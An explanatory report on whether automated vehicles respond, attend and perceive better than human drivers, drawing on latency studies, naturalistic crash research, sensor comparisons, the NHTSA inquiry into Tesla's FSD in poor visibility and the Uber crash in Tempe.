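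Newer software can be a good deal slower than PerceptIn's. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes field tests of large neural networks that turn sensor data directly into a driving plan. The researchers allowed 1.2 seconds from the newest image to the finished plan. The best-scoring network, DriveVA, met that limit only when they left out the time spent handling data before and after the network ran. With that time included, the median over 622 plans was 1.50 seconds, and every plan was late. That is as long as the slower driver took to respond in the stopping-distance example, and it doesn't include the brakes. The delay was consistent, with 95% of plans ready within about 1.6 seconds, but consistency helps little when every plan is late. These were research models on a test loop, not the software of a commercial fleet, and another candidate took 0.81 seconds. If a company reports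 only its network's running time, that figure is a minimum for the total latency and a poor guide to its actual length.

Two experiments tested how such delays affect driving. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), driving networks with up to 100 ms of artificial delay completed over 90% of their routes. Collisions jumped at about 150 ms, and by 200 ms the networks crashed on at least 83% of routes. *SWIFT* (2026) reports a similar simulator test in which performance held up at longer delays. Its system lost little at 100 ms, but its driving score fell from about 76 to 50 at half a second, and it could hardly drive at one second. Longer delays in that test also meant fewer decisions, down to one per second at the worst setting, so part of the decline may come from infrequent decisions rather than late ones.

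People can drive even if they need 600 ms to respond to a surprise, far longer than the 150 ms delay beyond which the networks' driving deteriorated sharply. This is probably because people steer towards where they expect the road and the other cars to be, whereas the networks in these tests acted on an old picture as if it were current. An automated vehicle that predicted better could therefore tolerate a longer delay. Koopman thinks the comparison of reflexes leaves out this ability to anticipate.

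### Slower than people in ordinary traffic

The best-known measurement of how an automated vehicle responds on public roads appears to contradict the industry's claim. *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) uses recordings that Waymo first released in 2019. The study covers 196 cases of a Waymo vehicle following a car with a human driver, 1,032 of one human driver following another, and 274 of a human driver following a Waymo vehicle. Each recording lasts 20 seconds and gives positions every tenth of a second. Most come from city streets on dry, sunny days.

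The researchers measured response time as the delay between a change in how the car in front was driving, such as from a steady speed to slowing down, and the matching change in the car behind. They found these changes with a wavelet transform, a mathematical tool that picks out abrupt changes in a signal, here the speed of each car. The average response time was 2.42 seconds for Waymo vehicles, 1.80 seconds for people following other human drivers, and 1.84 seconds for people following a Waymo vehicle.

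The Waymo vehicles responded more slowly for all five kinds of change examined, including pulling away after a stop. The evidence was weakest for the change most relevant to safety, from steady following to slowing down, where the difference was only marginally significant.

Hu and colleagues concluded that the vehicle was "deliberately delaying its action". A person's response consists of a reaction, a movement of the foot and sometimes an intentional wait. The machine has no foot to move, and they assumed it reacts about as fast as a person, so they attributed the extra time to waiting. That assumption came from research on adaptive cruise control, the feature in ordinary cars that keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and not from Waymo's system. If Waymo's computers were slower than a person in 2019, some of the 2.42 seconds was latency, and if they were faster, the deliberate wait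 was longer than the paper inferred.

Other measurements also suggest that the Waymo vehicles drove cautiously and without hurry. Their median headway, the time by which one car trails another, was about 3.5 seconds, against 2.7 for people, based on the distributions that the researchers fitted. In a queue, the Waymo vehicles left 10 metres from one car to the next, against 7.9 for people following people. They were never within two seconds of hitting the car in front at the speeds the two were travelling. In the researchers' model, the Waymo vehicles also appeared less likely than people to amplify a slowdown as it passed along a line of traffic.

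Adaptive cruise control gives a similar result. Lanaud, Ladino and Buisson (2021), in *First Observations about Response Times and Connectivity in a Vehicles Platooning Experiment*, used test-track data from five Cadillacs driving in a line while the lead car changed speed. The cars under adaptive cruise control took 2.78 seconds on average to respond to the car in front, more than twice the roughly 1.2 seconds reported for human drivers. That average comes from 24 responses to only seven speed changes, and the times varied widely (standard deviation 1.61 seconds). Lanaud and colleagues note that one earlier study found values half as long and another found values a second shorter.

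Cars using cooperative cruise control, which send each other their speed by radio, respond in only 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, according to earlier work that Hu and colleagues cite. So cars can respond far faster than they do with ordinary cruise control. Most of the delay in ordinary cruise control must come from detecting that the car ahead has changed speed and from how gently its makers tuned it to react.

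Waymo's recordings have weaknesses as a source for this kind of research. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared a collection of them with footage of driverless taxis that they filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix in January 2023. The recordings underrepresented short headways and sudden decelerations. One reason may be that Waymo smooths each vehicle's path using later images as well as earlier ones, which blurs abrupt braking. Hu and colleagues used a different Waymo collection, with positions marked by hand, so this problem may not apply to their study. However, they did filter their data to remove noise, and both collections consist of short clips from before 2021. Rahmani, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, describe wider doubts about whether data that automated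 vehicles gather about themselves and nearby traffic can support conclusions about behaviour.

Even if the 2.42 seconds is exactly right, it is weak evidence of how fast the car would respond in an emergency. If a car is following another at 30 mph with a headway of 3.5 seconds, about 47 metres, and the car in front starts slowing at 1 metre per second squared, the gap shrinks by less than 3 metres in 2.4 seconds. Waiting that long adds little risk, and it avoids braking for a slowdown that may be over in a moment. If a child instead runs out 17 metres ahead, a car that waits 2.4 seconds at the same speed will have travelled 32 metres before it brakes.

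Response time in ordinary following therefore mostly reflects how a driver, or a company's engineers, chose to balance comfort against closeness. In an emergency, that trade-off no longer applies, and response time reflects how quickly the driver or machine can perceive, decide and act. Waymo wrote in 2022 that human drivers take longer to respond when a situation develops more slowly. Even a driver with fast reflexes can be slow to respond to a car that is drifting gently closer. The study by Hu and colleagues therefore does not refute the claim of superhuman reflexes, and no measurement from ordinary traffic could confirm it.

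### The missing emergency measurement

Testing the claim directly would require measuring the time from when a hazard first becomes visible to the vehicle to when the brakes come on, over many emergencies, and publishing the full distribution of times, not just the average. No such measurement of a commercial driverless fleet appears to be public as of late 2026.

The collision in Santa Monica is the closest thing to a public example. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its system "immediately detected" the girl and "braked hard", which does not give a response time in milliseconds. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) reports that federal investigators also found that the vehicle detected her and braked heavily before the impact. Remote staff played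 no part in the braking. According to the NTSB, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 after the collision and later directed the vehicle to the kerb.

The speeds that Waymo released allow a rough estimate of how much sooner the vehicle braked than Waymo's modelled attentive driver would have. If both brake from 17 mph at 7 metres per second squared, slowing to the vehicle's impact speed of 6 mph takes 3.6 metres, and slowing to the modelled driver's 14 mph takes 1.3 metres. The vehicle would then have started braking about 2.3 metres earlier, or 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. If both brake at 5 metres per second squared, the lead is about 0.4 seconds.

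That lead is much smaller than the 1.2 seconds in the stopping-distance table, yet it accounts for the whole difference between a 14 mph impact and a 6 mph one. The estimate assumes that the vehicle and the modelled driver brake equally hard, and it depends on the response time Waymo gave the modelled driver. It also gives only the difference between the two response times, so the vehicle's own could be 0.2 seconds or 0.8, depending on when the girl came into view from between the stopped cars. The video that Cummings asked Waymo to release, together with the vehicle's record of when it braked, would probably show the vehicle's response time.

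## Sustained attention: what people lose and what a machine keeps

Response times apply to a driver who is looking at the road. A driver reading a message when a child steps out does not begin to respond until she looks up. A machine that reacts more slowly than an attentive driver could therefore still respond much sooner than an inattentive one.

### How attention fails at the wheel

Drivers look away from the road constantly, and most glances do no harm, but the danger grows with the length of a single glance. *In-depth Analysis of Crash Risk Associated with Eyes-off-road Duration* (Han, Guo and Klauer, 2023) compared video of drivers' eyes before crashes and near-crashes with video of ordinary driving. The risk changed most at glance lengths of 2.7 and 3.7 seconds. A car at 30 mph travels 36 metres in 2.7 seconds, and drivers in the study took a glance that long about once every 11 minutes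 of ordinary driving. They took fewer long glances while turning at junctions, but long glances there carried the highest risk.

One long glance away from the road is riskier than several short ones. *Teen Driving Performance Associated with Distraction, ADHD, and Other Risk Factors* (National Academies, 2025) reports that, among teenage drivers, a single glance of two seconds or more was associated with about five times the odds of a crash or near-crash, and short glances adding up to two seconds or more with about three times the odds. The researchers attribute the difference to drivers picking up at least some information about the road when they keep looking back.

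A driver can also look at the road and miss what is there. Her eyes may pass over a motorcycle at a junction, but she pulls out in front of it because she is expecting cars or thinking about work. Safety researchers call this "looked but failed to see". These errors are hard to count because the driver appears to be paying attention on video.

Research on phone conversations shows how hard such lapses are to measure. SWOV, the Dutch road safety research institute, notes that talking on the phone impairs driving in simulators, yet American data from real traffic show no significant rise in crashes. One possible reason is that drivers choose easy moments to talk, such as a wait at a red light, whereas people in a simulator take the call when the experimenter tells them to. If so, people partly make up for their limited attention by choosing when to talk.

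Fatigue and alcohol each impair many driving abilities at once. *Wake Up Call 2026 Update*, a report for the Governors Highway Safety Association (Macek, 2026), cites an experiment in which 17 to 19 hours without sleep impaired people at least as much as a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. Police can test for alcohol after a crash, but drowsiness is harder to detect because the impact wakes the driver. Police reports recorded drowsy drivers in only 1.5% of fatal crashes in 2023.

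Even a rested, sober person gets worse at watching when very little happens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth showed this in Britain in the 1940s, when the air force wanted to know how long radar operators could usefully search for submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and reported when it occasionally took a double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and a long, empty motorway offers similar conditions.

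### How much inattention contributes to crashes

The best evidence comes from naturalistic studies, which record volunteers' driving with cameras and sensors in their own cars. In the largest American one, more than 3,500 people drove over 35 million miles between 2010 and 2013. Tom Dingus and colleagues analysed 905 of its more serious crashes (Virginia Tech, *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database*, 2016). They compared the drivers with examples of "model driving" from the same study, in which the driver was alert, attentive and sober. Drivers did something distracting more than half of the time, and distraction that took their eyes off the road more than doubled their risk of crashing.

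Dingus and colleagues also found driver-related factors in nearly 90% of the crashes. Those factors include errors such as braking badly or not knowing the road, so the figure doesn't measure inattention alone.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy-Driving Crashes* classed a driver as drowsy if their eyes were closed in at least 12% of video frames from the last three minutes before the crash. It found that 9.5% of all crashes, and 19% of crashes in darkness, involved a drowsy driver. Macek estimates the drowsy share of ordinary driving at 1.57%.

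The formula used earlier for phones turns such figures into the share of crashes that would disappear if the lapse did.

| Lapse | Share of driving time | Risk compared with not doing it | Share of crashes that would disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any distraction | About half | About 2 times | About 33% |
| Drowsiness | 1.57% | About 6.6 times | About 8% |
| Texting, browsing or dialling | 1.8% | 2.56 times | About 3% |
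| Holding a phone | 1.1% | 2.05 times | About 1% |

The two phone rows use SWOV's figures. The drowsiness risk comes from comparing 9.5% of crashes with 1.57% of driving, which is a rough comparison because the analysts may have judged drowsiness slightly differently in the two sets of video. The top row is the least certain, because "any distraction" combines texting with mild activities such as talking to passengers, which took up 12% of driving time and did not significantly raise the risk. *Distractions and emotions* (Hankey, 2016), a summary by one of Dingus's co-authors, applies the doubled risk to all distracted driving, but the press release applies it to activities that take the eyes off the road. If only some distractions double the risk, far fewer than a third of crashes would be avoided.

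Phones have changed since 2013. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) matched nearly 17,000 police-reported crashes with data from safe-driving apps. Drivers had used a phone within 30 seconds of impact in 7% of single-vehicle crashes and 8% of two-vehicle crashes, but police had recorded phone use in less than 1%. The app figures include navigation, and nobody knows how many of those drivers would have crashed anyway. People who install a safe-driving app may also be more careful than most. Still, based on these results, 24%, the top of the range implied by Farrah's Senate figures, looks too high for phones alone.

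The naturalistic study contained no fatal crashes, so researchers have had to estimate the role of drowsiness in them with statistical models. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Drowsy Driving in Fatal Crashes, United States, 2017–2021* (2024) estimated that 17.6% of 152,174 fatal crashes involved a drowsy driver, almost twelve times the share in police reports. NHTSA cites a range of 2% to 20% for the share of traffic deaths linked to drowsy driving. For distraction, IIHS says in *Distracted driving* that there are "no reliable estimates" of how many crashes it causes.

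### The estimate that a third of crashes would vanish

In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, IIHS researchers Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) tried to work out what a machine would gain from attention and sobriety alone. They imagined that every vehicle drove itself but took the same risks as people. They used 5,471 crashes that federal investigators had examined in detail between 2005 and 2007. Each involved a call for an ambulance and at least one vehicle that needed a tow.

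*Human error and self-driving cars* (IIHS, 2020) sorts drivers' mistakes into five categories: perceiving, predicting, planning, controlling the vehicle, and incapacity through drink, drugs, illness or sleep. It assumes that automated vehicles would prevent a crash only if the errors were all in perception or a driver was incapacitated. Perception accounted for 23% of crashes and incapacity for 10%, about a third in total. Other driver errors, such as speeding or misjudging a gap, accounted for 61%, vehicle failures for 2%, and unknown causes for 4%.

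PAVE, a coalition of automated vehicle companies and advocacy groups, objected at once. Its *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020) argued that developers can program a vehicle never to speed or break traffic laws, behaviour to which the study attributed 38% of crashes. Adding this to the original 34% gives 72%. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study*, the coalition compared the IIHS approach to saying that a marble "won't roll very far if it's not round".

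PAVE has a point, since no developer sets out to build a car that speeds. But the IIHS researchers were estimating what would happen if automated vehicles drove too much like people, so the two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested. The 72% is also optimistic, because speeding contributed to many crashes that might have happened anyway, and the planning category includes driving too fast for the conditions, which a vehicle can do while obeying the speed limit. Koopman suspects this happened in Santa Monica.

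The figure of a third is the relevant one for the narrower question of what attention is worth, but it could be too low or too high. Mueller (2022) notes in *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* that the sample covers only 6 a.m. to midnight, which leaves out the hours when drunk and sleepy drivers are most common. The sample also predates the spread of smartphones. The estimate counts only crashes caused by perception errors alone, so it excludes those in which a driver was both speeding and looking at a phone, even though attention might have prevented the crash. It could be too high because it assumes that sensors work perfectly and systems never malfunction.

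### What steady attention means in a machine

An automated vehicle processes its surroundings on a regular schedule. One that issues ten commands a second, as PerceptIn's did, completes 27 cycles during a 2.7-second glance and 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. It processes the view behind as regularly as the view ahead, and treats the last cycle the same as the first. Busy scenes can slow its computing, but boredom, alcohol and lack of sleep do not affect it.

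The timetable guarantees that the software examines each new set of images, but not that it interprets them correctly. The best-known failure of this kind is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across the road. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) describes how the system first struggled to identify her, then failed to predict that she would cross in front of the vehicle, and then failed to steer or brake correctly. The NTSB found that the sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, which is ample time to stop from about 40 mph. The software monitored the road throughout, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been moving.

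Mud, ice, road spray or a dead insect on a lens can also blind a vehicle in one direction until something cleans it. Overlapping sensors reduce the risk, and a vehicle that detects the blockage can slow down or pull over. A thin film of dirt is worse, because the software still receives a plausible but blurred image and may not detect the problem. Drowsy people similarly often don't realise how drowsy they are, but engineers can build a check for dirty sensors into the vehicle.

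Faults also differ from human lapses in that vehicles share them. When one driver nods off, the driver in the next car is no more likely to do so, but if a software update makes a vehicle ignore a certain kind of barrier, every vehicle with that update ignores it, at every hour of the day. If such barriers are rare, the fault can go unnoticed for a long time and then cause several crashes in a week. A repair reaches the whole fleet as quickly as the fault did.

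### Why partial automation makes human attention worse

The safety driver in the Uber vehicle was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone. Drivers of Level 2 cars have much the same job, and IIHS warns that its monotony can lead to "attention fatigue" and that many drivers trust the technology too much. These two problems make each other worse. Because the car steers and controls its speed, the driver has fewer reasons to look at the road, and after many uneventful hours she comes to believe that looking away is safe. When the system makes a mistake, she has to notice it, work out what is going on and act after a long period of doing very little.

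Recent simulator work suggests that the effect depends on what else the driver has to do. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 34 people sitting in a real Peugeot in front of a panoramic screen. The simulated car had Level 3 automation and sometimes prompted them to take over. Participants had no other task, and the share of time they looked through the windscreen did not differ significantly between automated and manual driving. However, they looked about 60% more at a tablet displaying the car's status during automated driving.

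The request to take over had a larger effect. When it came, the share of time people spent looking outside fell by about a third compared with automated driving, and the share spent looking at the tablet rose more than fivefold. Looking at the tablet was reasonable because it showed the messages about the handover, but this took people's eyes off the road just as they became responsible for driving.

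Cai and colleagues contrast their design with earlier studies in which people had something else to do. In one, by Pipkorn and colleagues (2024), drivers directed 41% of their gaze at the road during automated driving, compared with 75% when they drove themselves. This larger drop is probably closer to real life, because most people on a long commute have a phone within reach. Neither result applies directly to Level 2, where the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. But Cai and colleagues also cite a 2013 experiment in which drivers paid less attention to the road when several automated systems helped them than when a simpler one did.

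Crash data on partial automation are limited. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Praises Automatic Rear Braking While Condemning Partially Automated Driving* covers a paper by IIHS and its sister institute that found no tangible safety benefit from the technology in certain Nissans and BMWs. According to the article, the data did not show which systems were switched on, so the result could mean either that the technology failed to help or that drivers seldom used it.

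Carmakers have responded with cameras that watch the driver and alerts that sound a chime or shake the seat when she looks away or seems sleepy. A short limit on how long she can look away annoys people who are driving safely, but a long one allows dangerous glances. Han and colleagues recommend a shorter limit for turns at junctions than for open road.

### Typical drivers and attentive drivers

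If people were distracted for half of their driving and distraction doubled their crash risk, the average driver would have 1.5 times the risk of an attentive one. A machine that only matched the attentive driver would crash a third less often than average.

According to IIHS, Waymo's crash rate is more than a third below average, so if attention accounts for a reduction of about a third, other things must be contributing, such as slower driving. The gain over typical drivers may also be larger for deaths than for minor crashes, because drowsiness appears to contribute more to fatal crashes. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment*, Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues expect automated vehicles to eliminate the many crashes caused by impaired, distracted or reckless drivers, but they are much less sure about crashes for which no driver is directly responsible.

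A machine's unbroken attention gives it no advantage over a driver who is already alert and looking at the hazard, so only the difference in response time remains. But even an alert driver looks in one direction at a time. A driver watching for a gap in traffic from the left can miss a cyclist on the pavement to the right without any lapse in attention.

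## Seeing in every direction and recognising what is there

A driver watching traffic on her left can miss a cyclist on her right because of how the human eye is built. A person looking straight ahead has a field of view of about 200 degrees but sees sharply in only about 2 degrees of it, roughly a thumb's width at arm's length. Ten degrees to the side, sharpness falls to about a fifth of its central level. The outer field detects movement well, so the driver may notice something moving, but she has to look directly at it to find out what it is.

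The driver relies on mirrors to see behind her, but they show only part of the road and leave a gap on each side of the car where a motorcycle can ride unnoticed. To check the gap over her shoulder, she has to look away from the road ahead for most of a second.

The pillars on either side of the windscreen hide more. Schoettle (2017), in *Sensor Fusion*, a University of Michigan comparison of human and machine sensing, drew each pillar as a blind spot of about 10 degrees, which covers a strip 3.5 metres wide at a distance of 20 metres. Two vehicles that approach a junction at steady speeds and will reach it together stay at the same angle to each other, so a car that starts out behind the pillar can remain there until the crash. A driver can lean forward a few inches to see round the pillar, and sometimes past the edge of a parked van.

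### What a current sensor set covers

Each camera on an automated vehicle records its whole image in similar detail, so the vehicle has no sharp centre of vision to point at things. The table's figures for eyes are Schoettle's, except for the width of the sharp centre. The sensor figures are Waymo's for its sixth-generation system, which began driving without a human driver in February 2026.

| | Driver's eyes | Waymo's sixth generation |
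|---|---|---|
| Number | 2 | 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars |
| Coverage at any moment | About 120° with both eyes, sharp in about 2° | 360°, with overlaps |
| Range by day | At least 1,000 m | Up to 500 m |
| Range at night | About 75 m under dipped headlights | Up to 500 m |
| Viewpoint | One place, but able to turn and lean | Several places, all fixed to the vehicle |

The 500-metre range is a best case, and not every sensor reaches that far. Waymo's *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads* gives a range of 300 metres for the previous generation's lidar and more than 500 metres for its cameras.

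By day, people can see farther than the sensors can detect, though a driver in town rarely needs to see a kilometre ahead. At night, the sensors have a much longer range than human eyes. Schoettle calculated that a driver who responds in 1.6 seconds can stop within 75 metres on a dry road only at 53 mph or less. On a wet road with a slower response, the limit is 37 mph. Many people drive faster than that on unlit roads. A vehicle with a radar range of 250 metres could in principle stop from 130 mph, provided that its software recognises the radar echo as something to stop for.

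The number of sensors is a poor guide to how much they cover. Engadget's *Waymo’s sixth-generation autonomous fleet has fewer sensors ‘without compromising safety’* reports that Waymo cut its cameras from 29 to 13 and its lidars from five to four. Waymo (2026) explains that its new 17-megapixel cameras cover the same surroundings with fewer units. An image of that size is about 5,000 pixels wide. Assuming for illustration that one camera spans 90 degrees, each pixel would cover about 0.02 degrees, which is also Schoettle's figure for the finest detail the eye can resolve. The eye resolves that much detail only at the centre of its vision, while the camera would do so across the whole image.

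Sensors at a vehicle's front corners can also see along a road sooner than a driver, who sits about two metres behind the front bumper. When she pulls out of an alley, the front of the car is in the road before she can see along it. Waymo's vehicles carry microphones that can detect a siren and its direction of travel before the ambulance comes into view.

None of this helps with a hazard that is fully hidden, such as the girl in Santa Monica before she came out from between the stopped cars.

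### What has changed since 2017

Schoettle adapted the 1951 Fitts list to driving and, like the psychologists who wrote it, judged people better than machines at reasoning and perception. He then rated each kind of sensor against the human eye.

| | Eyes | Radar | Lidar | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an object | Good | Good | Good | Fair |
| Telling what it is | Good | Poor | Fair | Good |
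| Judging distance | Fair | Good | Good | Fair |
| Finding edges | Good | Poor | Good | Good |
| Following lanes | Good | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Range | Good | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Bad weather | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Darkness | Poor | Good | Good | Fair |

Eyes are rated "good" in five of the eight rows, and at least one sensor is rated "good" in every row. A vehicle with all three sensors may still not beat a person at everything, because the best grades do not simply add up. In fog, where only radar still works well, a vehicle may detect something without identifying it, while a person may do neither.

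Schoettle also found cases in which a driver could see a hazard that the sensors missed. People can sometimes see through the windows of the car alongside, and in 2017 they could see much farther than lidar could. He analysed a junction where two vehicles approach at right angles, each at 40 mph. A driver with a clear view could see the other vehicle for at least the last seven seconds. Lidar with a range of 150 metres detected it with just under six seconds left, and the cameras detected it with about five seconds left or not at all. The machine needed much less time to stop, but it detected the other vehicle later, so both it and the driver had about four seconds to spare. Schoettle estimated the machine's half-second response time from conversations with people in the industry, because he found too little published data.

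With lidar that reaches 300 metres, the same calculation gives nearly 12 seconds of warning instead of six. In a town, a building or a parked lorry will usually block the view at a much shorter distance, so the extra range matters most on open roads.

His assessment of perception has become outdated faster. He cited CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters and picture grids that websites use to block software, as evidence that machines handle ambiguous patterns badly, but software now solves them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes using models trained on both images and language to interpret scenes such as a police officer giving hand signals at a crash. Waymo also treats its detailed maps as a kind of memory, which helps when visibility is poor and frees computing power for whatever is new or moving.

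To compensate for short range and blocked views, Schoettle proposed that vehicles report their positions to one another by radio. Radio can reach round a corner, which cameras and lidar cannot, but few cars carry the equipment. He acknowledged that the system would not detect animals or fallen cargo, and it would also miss a child running into the road, because none of them carries a transmitter.

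### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Most companies that build automated vehicles combine cameras with radar and lidar. Tesla began moving to cameras alone in 2021. Its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Level 2, but Tesla intends the camera-only approach to work without anyone watching the road.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that people drive with their eyes, so a car should be able to drive with cameras alone. He also argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software has to decide which one to use when they disagree. Tesla relies on its fleet's driving experience as well. It wrote that the fleet covers half a million miles every three and a half minutes, and that FSD "can react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare".

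The argument from human eyes shows that cameras could be enough for a system that understands scenes as well as a person does, but not that today's software understands them that well. It also gives no reason to expect such a system to outperform people where human sight fails, in fog, in glare or beyond the headlights. Tesla's camera-based system covers all directions at once, unlike a driver's eyes, but without radar it cannot detect objects when light does not get through. Fog droplets are about a hundredth of a millimetre across, large enough to scatter visible light and lidar pulses, while radar waves are several millimetres long and pass through with little loss.

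In August 2026, Waymo argued that cameras alone are not enough for a safe driverless service at scale, because each kind of sensor makes up for weaknesses in the others. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*) that when the company trained its models, visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed. "If you just can't see it, the AI can't do much," he said.

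Waymo gave no figures for that test. It has also spent more than 15 years building vehicles this way and would benefit from a standard that requires several sensors. Axios concluded that the company's experience matters but does not settle the debate, because advances in AI could still provide a faster route.

In clear daylight, a camera image probably contains everything a competent driver uses, and better software could close most of the gap. In thick fog, the image is missing information, and no software can recover all of it. A vehicle with only cameras could still drive safely by slowing down, as a careful person does, but it first has to detect that its view has deteriorated. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's system detects this.

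### The investigation of Tesla in poor visibility

NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes. By March 18, 2026, when it moved to a more detailed stage called an engineering analysis, it had identified nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Chakraborty (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the inquiry now covers 3.2 million cars and that the agency needs this stage before it can seek a recall. Electrek reported that NHTSA was examining six more incidents.

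Tesla had already changed the software that detects a degraded view. By the company's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Tesla also said in 2025 that reading the camera's raw light measurements, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the loss of performance in glare. That is plausible, because processing an image can throw away contrast in glare. The method can help less with fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the lens.

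NHTSA's latest published step is a letter of July 2, 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In it, the agency requests everything connected with an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. It also asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed its degraded-view alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and asks the company to account for public statements including Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Tesla's answers were due on August 12, and the investigation was still open in early December.

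Nine crashes among millions of cars do not show that cameras are worse than human eyes in fog, because people also crash in fog and glare, and nobody has published a comparison of the two rates. Tesla also told investigators about gaps in its data, so it may have missed some crashes. The letter includes a request for the figures that would help most, which are the distances at which the system can detect an object and identify it in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

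### Detection without recognition in Tempe

The Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had cameras, radar and lidar, and none of them failed. She was pushing a bicycle across a dark but street-lit road. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did, second by second.

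| Seconds before impact | What the software classed her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
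| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, though partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The entries in the right-hand column result from two design choices. The software discarded her track each time it gave her a new label, so it often had only one position and could not calculate a speed, and it usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for a new track to build up, the software predicted that she would move as things with that label normally do, and vehicles and bicycles in a lane normally travel along it. It never classed her as a pedestrian because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

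With 3.9 seconds left, the car was 74 metres away and needed about 29 metres to stop at the hardest braking Uber allowed, 7 metres per second squared. When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had about 22 metres left. Uber's engineers worried about violent braking for false alarms, so they designed the system to hold off emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. The system did not alert her when that second began. The delay was about six times as long as the average computing time on PerceptIn's vehicles.

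When the second was up, the software calculated that it could not avoid the crash within its braking limit. In such cases it was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gently instead of braking fully. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If it had braked as hard as it was allowed to from the moment it recognised the emergency, it would have hit her at about 18 mph, assuming the brakes reached full force at once. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

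The crash gives some support to Musk's point about sensors that disagree. Radar detected Herzberg first and estimated her speed. When lidar detected her four-tenths of a second later, the software treated her as a new object and discarded the speed estimate. Uber kept all three kinds of sensor but changed how the software combined them, so that a new label no longer erased an object's history.

An attentive driver would probably have done better than the car, despite seeing Herzberg later. The collision reconstructionists Griffiths and Van Staveren (2023) estimated that an average driver would have seen her 2.8 seconds before impact, half the warning the sensors gave, and could have stopped about a metre short of her. They assumed that the headlights were the only light, but there were also street lamps, and investigators who visited at the same hour found visibility considerably better than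 the car's video suggests, so an attentive driver may have had longer. The NTSB concluded that the safety driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been watching. It named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That suggests the sensors had supplied enough information. It is much weaker evidence of how the revised software would handle another unusual pedestrian, because Uber's engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this case.

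## Automated vehicles against a model of an attentive driver

Two specialists had to study one crash in detail to estimate that an average driver could have stopped before hitting Elaine Herzberg. Companies and regulators want to make that comparison for thousands of situations, including some that have never happened, so they simulate a reference driver in the vehicle's place and see which does better. The reference driver's performance depends on how soon it responds and how fast it is travelling when the trouble starts, both of which its designers choose.

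### How NIEON decides when a person would brake

Waymo's older reference driver is NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It mainly predicts when an attentive person would begin to brake or swerve. Waymo argues that reaction times measured in a laboratory, where people respond to a set signal, overestimate how long drivers take to react on a real road when a situation develops fast, and underestimate it when a situation develops slowly.

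NIEON starts from what the driver expects, for instance that an oncoming car waiting to turn left will let her pass. It measures her response time from the moment the car first does something that contradicts this expectation, which Waymo calls the onset of surprise. Her response time depends on how fast the contrary evidence builds up. She brakes sooner if the car lurches across her path than if it creeps forward, because a creeping car might still be waiting.

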